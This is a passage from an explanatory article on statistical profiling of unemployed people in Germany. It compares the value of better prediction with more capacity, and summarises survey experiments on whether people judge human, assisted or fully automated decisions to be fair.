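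The papers' largest gap is their assumption that being selected for support is good for a jobseeker. Some programmes do not work, and Kern and colleagues warn that compulsory participation after a false alarm can be a burden. The people at highest risk also may not gain the most, as in the earlier example of Ali and Marta. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses an American experiment that randomly assigned unemployed people to reemployment services, whose results the economist Dan Black and colleagues published in 2003. People's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them. If that holds in Germany, a more accurate risk score would find more people in need without preventing more unemployment for each course offered.

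### Better predictions or more capacity

Suppose the support does help, and an employment service has some money to spare. It could buy a better model or see more people. Kern later worked on this choice with two other researchers. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, define the value of a system as the share of at-risk people it finds. They then compare two ways of raising that share:

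prediction-access ratio = gain from more capacity / gain from better prediction

A ratio of 2 means that the service would find twice as many additional people by expanding capacity one step as by improving prediction quality by a step of the same size. It should then expand capacity unless that step costs more than twice as much.

They measure prediction quality by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. In a simplified version of the problem, outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves. If the service can see a share α of people and wants to find the worst-off share β, the value is

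V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

where Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a cut-off on a standard bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that two such variables, with correlation √R², both fall below their cut-offs. Take β = 0.15, roughly the German share of long-term cases, and R² = 0.15. Raising capacity from 10% to 25% lifts the share found from about 23% to 47%. To get the same gain with capacity still at 10%, R² would have to rise to about 0.64, far above what models of people's lives usually achieve.

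Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the German records. They used 553,980 episodes that began between 2010 and 2015, and predicted the length of unemployment in days, up to 24 months. They trained on 2010 and 2011 and tested on 2015, so that every outcome in the training data would have been known before the test period began. The two earlier papers did not take this precaution, although a service profiling people in January 2016 could not yet know which people registered in late 2015 would stay out of work for a year. The omission seems to have made little difference, because the new model found 28% of long-term cases at 10% capacity and 56% at 25%, almost the same as in the earlier papers.

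The model's R² was 0.15. At that level, adding ten percentage points of capacity generally helped the service find more people at risk than raising R² by 0.10 did. To reach 75% of those at risk, the service needed capacity for a share of the population about 25 percentage points larger than the at-risk share. If 150 of 1,000 newly unemployed people were at risk, it would have to see about 400 to find about 113 of the 150.

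Better prediction is worth more when an employment service has no useful predictions and can already see at least a tenth of jobseekers. It is also worth more when predictions are nearly perfect and capacity roughly matches need. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort", and most employment services are somewhere in between.

The result depends on prices, though, because reaching another tenth of the population may not cost the same as raising R² by 0.1. If the added capacity costs four times as much, improving prediction becomes the better investment in many more cases. The measure of value also leaves out false alarms, which is reasonable for a short interview with a caseworker but not for a compulsory course.

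The study also tested a much simpler model, a decision tree that reaches any result in at most four questions. It fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker could explain it to a jobseeker. Its R² was about 5% lower than the complex model's, and it lost between 1% and 8% of the system's value, depending on capacity. A service could make up the loss by seeing a few more people.

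## A survey experiment on whether people or machines decide more fairly

Perceived fairness is how fair people think a decision process is once they know roughly how it works. Unlike fairness measures such as error rates and selection gaps, it can't be calculated without asking people's opinions. It matters to a public employment service because research on procedural justice links it to whether people comply with public authorities. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues studied it in *Humans versus machines* (2022) using a vignette experiment, a survey in which respondents rate short descriptions whose details vary at random. Kreuter, Bach and Florian Keusch of the University of Mannheim were co-authors.

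### The 42 descriptions

The descriptions covered four settings, and in three of them the decision could either help or punish someone:

| Setting | Helping decision | Punishing decision | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Offering exclusive products | Restricting credit | 12 |
| Company | Hiring | Dismissal during probation | 12 |
| Prison | Early release | None | 6 |
| Employment service | Offering support | Cutting benefits | 12 |

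The researchers wrote six versions of each decision, varying the data (with or without information about the person from the internet) and the decider (mainly human, human with an automated recommendation, or fully automated). They left out a punitive prison decision because they thought it too problematic to show respondents.

The employment-service descriptions about support all begin with a local office that has developed a computer program for assigning it. The program uses a jobseeker's past employment and unemployment, and in some versions also what the internet contains about her. What happens next depends on the decider:

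| Version | Who compares her with past participants who succeeded | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly human | An employee | The employee |
| Recommendation | The program, which then recommends a decision | The employee |
| Fully automated | The program | The program |

This comparison differs from a risk score because it picks out people who resemble successful participants. Marta, the hypothetical jobseeker from earlier, could rank high on one and low on the other. The ratings therefore apply to a related kind of system, not to the Austrian model or the German ones.

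After each description, respondents rated how fair and how acceptable it was to make a decision this way, each on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very".

### Who answered, and how the model works

In July 2021, the researchers put the questions to the German Internet Panel, a long-running online survey of people aged 16 to 75. The panel recruits its members from a random sample of the population, and in its first two recruitment rounds it lent or gave devices to people who had none. Random sampling makes the opinions less likely to come from an unusual group, such as people who fill in online surveys for money.

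Each respondent read one randomly chosen version from each setting, in random order. Random assignment guards against the possibility that the people who rated full automation were more sceptical to begin with. The groups who read different versions differed only by chance, so a clear gap between their ratings must come from the wording. In all, 3,930 people gave 15,525 fairness ratings, about 650 for each prison version and 320 for each of the others.

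Even a random sample can be unrepresentative if some people are less willing to take part. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, Szafran and Bach (2024) analysed written answers from the same survey and report that 51% of their respondents had a high level of education and only 4% a low one. People with little schooling are more likely to be unemployed, so the survey probably included too few of the people who depend most on employment services.

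To analyse the ratings, Kern and colleagues used an ordinal probit model, which suits answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them. It treats each answer as a rough reading of an underlying opinion that can take any value. Three cut-offs divide the range of opinion into the four answers. The chance that someone answers "somewhat fair" or "very fair" is then

P = Φ(b + s − c)

where b is the person's general leaning, s is the effect of the description, c is the cut-off between "a little" and "somewhat" fair, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose b = 0 and c = 0.5. With s = 0 the chance is 31%, and a feature that lowers opinion by 0.4 reduces it to 18%. The model needs b because each person gave up to four ratings, which tend to resemble one another. About half of the variation that the descriptions did not explain came from such differences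 between people.

### Which decisions people thought fair

Respondents chose the two lower answers more often than the two upper ones, so they were somewhat sceptical overall. They thought decisions at the bank and the employment service were fairer than those at the company and the prison.

On average, respondents rated an automated recommendation with a human final decision about as fair as a mainly human decision, and both as fairer than full automation. In the bank setting, they even preferred the recommendation. The drop in ratings for full automation was largest in the company and prison settings. The employment service received higher overall ratings than either, but the gap between human and fully automated decisions was still wider there than at the bank. Other surveys have found similar doubts about automation in parole and hiring. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review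 of public attitudes, cites 56% of respondents who found automated risk assessment for parole unacceptable and 57% who rejected automated screening of job applicants' CVs.

The three versions differ in who compares the data and who decides. Respondents seem to have cared a good deal about who decides but little about who compares the data. That would be convenient for an employment service, since most of the time a program saves comes from comparing the data.

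Using internet data lowered the ratings slightly. Kern and colleagues explain that people expect data to stay in the setting they came from. People would expect an employment office to use a record of past jobs but not a holiday photo, even if the photo improved the prediction.

In the regression, respondents rated helping decisions as fairer than punishing ones, specifically at the company and the employment service. But the University of Mannheim's *Beurteilung des Einsatzes von automatisierten Entscheidungen in verschiedenen Lebensbereichen*, a short public summary of the study, reports that the raw averages slightly favoured punishing decisions. The prison setting probably explains the difference, because it had only a helping version, received low ratings, and supplied about 40% of all ratings of helping decisions. Suppose 40% of people find helping decisions fair in the other three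 settings, 38% find punishing ones fair there, and 25% find the prison decision fair. The average for helping decisions is then 34%, below the 38% for punishing ones, even though people find helping decisions fairer in the settings that have both versions. The regression accounts for the setting, so it is the better guide.

Respondents' own characteristics mattered less. Those worried about sharing personal data gave lower ratings in every setting except prison, where they objected mainly to full automation. People over 60 rated bank decisions lower than younger people did, but were more favourable to recommendations in the company setting. Women rated company decisions slightly lower than men did but found full automation at the employment service more acceptable, which is surprising after the Austrian anger over points deducted for women. But the researchers estimated dozens of such differences,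 and a few would stand out by chance. They did not compare Germans with non-Germans, so the results cannot show how the group that the German models most often overlooked would judge such a system.

### Adding a purely human decision

In a University of Mannheim article about the study, Keusch concluded that people object to algorithms without human scrutiny, not to "the deployment of algorithms as such". The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Every description included a computer program, even the mainly human one, so nobody rated a caseworker deciding without one. The general scepticism may be about the program, but the design cannot show this. Szafran and Bach concede that the mainly human version was ambiguous. Some people who read it cited the advantages of AI to explain their ratings.

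In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) included a purely human decision. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant read about one type of decider in three settings: sending police to areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and matching refugees with places where they might find work. Participants rated fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

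| Who assesses the case | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and official, every time | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official only | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Usually the computer alone, sometimes also the official | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Computer only, with no human override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Combining the computer with an active official scored higher than the official alone, partly because participants expected the combination to be more accurate. That advantage disappeared when the official usually relied on the computer, even though the official still had the final say. The German descriptions do not specify how carefully the employee considers the recommendation. If respondents imagined an attentive caseworker, their approval may not extend to a service like the Polish one, where caseworkers rarely overruled the system.

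Participants also rated the computer about as accurate as the official, but less fair. Showing that a model is accurate may therefore do little to make full automation seem fair. The differences are modest, at most 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, and 63% of the participants were men. The order of the four versions is therefore more informative than the exact scores.

### Refusals and reasons

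Respondents in both experiments judged a procedure without knowing its result, though in practice people often encounter a procedure through a letter that tells them the result. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed such letters to 4,250 people in Germany, selected to match the population in age, gender and education. The letters concerned a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Each letter had either an official's signature or a statement that the decision was fully automated.

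The researchers also varied the reasons given for the decision. In the daycare case, a mother received a letter saying that she would not get a place in a bilingual centre. Some letters gave no reason, some only mentioned the applicable regulations, and some stated the general rule for allocating places. Others added a reason specific to her, either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

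When a letter gave no individual reason, people rated human decisions at least 0.47 points fairer than automated ones on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.17 points when the letter stated the cause of the decision and to 0.21 when it described what would have changed the result. With a reason, the gap was no longer statistically significant in the refugee and university cases, but it still was in the daycare case. Giving a reason mattered more than having a person sign the letter. In the regression estimates, an automated letter that stated the cause scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reason.

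Employment services may find this harder to achieve than daycare offices. A full daycare centre is a single, easily understood reason, whereas a gradient boosting model combines 157 predictors. The four-question decision tree tested on German records could provide a similarly simple reason. But the true reason might be that the jobseeker is too young to count as high-risk, which she cannot change.

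People may also react differently when the decision is about them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want a procedure for themselves and for the public, and found no apparent difference, but the participants were only imagining a decision. In six experiments with 2,794 participants on decisions by organisations, people who received an unfavourable decision thought AI was fairer than a human and reacted less negatively to it. This may be because a refusal from a person is easier to attribute to dislike or prejudice. A respondent in the German survey similarly wrote that full automation could give a chance to people who had not found work because of their appearance.

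*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review by Christopher Starke and colleagues, found fourteen studies that compared human and algorithmic decisions, and their results were also mixed. In a Dutch survey about decisions in general, 54% of respondents expected AI to make the fairer decision and 33% expected a human to. In studies of specific tasks, people tended to favour algorithms for simple tasks and humans for tasks that need intuition or judgement. This may be why Germans objected less to automation at a bank than in hiring, though Kern and colleagues did not ask respondents how complex or important they thought each decision was.

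### What people mean by fair

Kern and colleagues deliberately left "fair" undefined so that respondents would apply their own idea of it. Ratings of fairness and acceptability were almost interchangeable, with a rank correlation of 0.907, where 1 would mean an identical order. Respondents may have meant the same thing by both words, or some may have repeated their first answer to save effort. Either way, the ratings are better evidence of general approval than of any particular idea of fairness.

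The written answers give more detail. The survey asked people to explain their first fairness rating, and Szafran and Bach sorted 3,404 usable answers into 23 reasons, with up to five per answer. These are some of them:

| Reason | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is unique, so comparisons are wrong | 745 | 22% |
| Data show only part of a person's life | 600 | 18% |
| Only humans should decide about humans | 513 | 15% |
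| A program is a useful aid if a human decides | 404 | 12% |
| The person should have a chance to talk to someone | 388 | 11% |
| Algorithms are objective | 169 | 5% |
| Some people may lose access to jobs, credit or help | 134 | 4% |
| Human deciders may simply follow the program | 32 | 1% |
| The data contain past discrimination | 11 | 0.3% |

One respondent noted that a long gap in employment could be due to three years of cancer or parental leave, which would not show in the records a program compares. Marta's years of caring for her father left the same kind of gap. The most common objection was that people are too different to compare. This applies to any statistical profiling, even if a caseworker has the final say or error rates are equalised.

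Past discrimination in the data came up in only 11 answers, although it is a central concern of research on measured fairness. People may still care about it. The descriptions gave no error rates, so respondents could not tell whether a program overlooked one group more than another. The public can therefore approve of a system that treats people unequally.

Conversely, participants in one set of comparisons in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) rated an affirmative algorithm, which favours disadvantaged groups, two points lower on fairness than a neutral one. Its rating did not clearly differ from that of a discriminatory algorithm. People could react similarly to separate cut-offs for women and men, which narrowed the gap between the two groups in the Viennese test, if a service did not explain the cut-offs.

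Attitudes can also change quickly. The German survey took place 16 months before the release of ChatGPT, and one respondent wrote that they could not imagine a computer program for such a decision. In another study in his dissertation, Gerdon found that acceptance of the use of health data in Germany rose clearly between July 2019 and the first months of the pandemic in 2020. He concludes that public acceptance at one time is not permanent permission. An employment service that wanted to rely on the 2021 results would first have to repeat the survey, preferably with jobseekers and a description of its own system.
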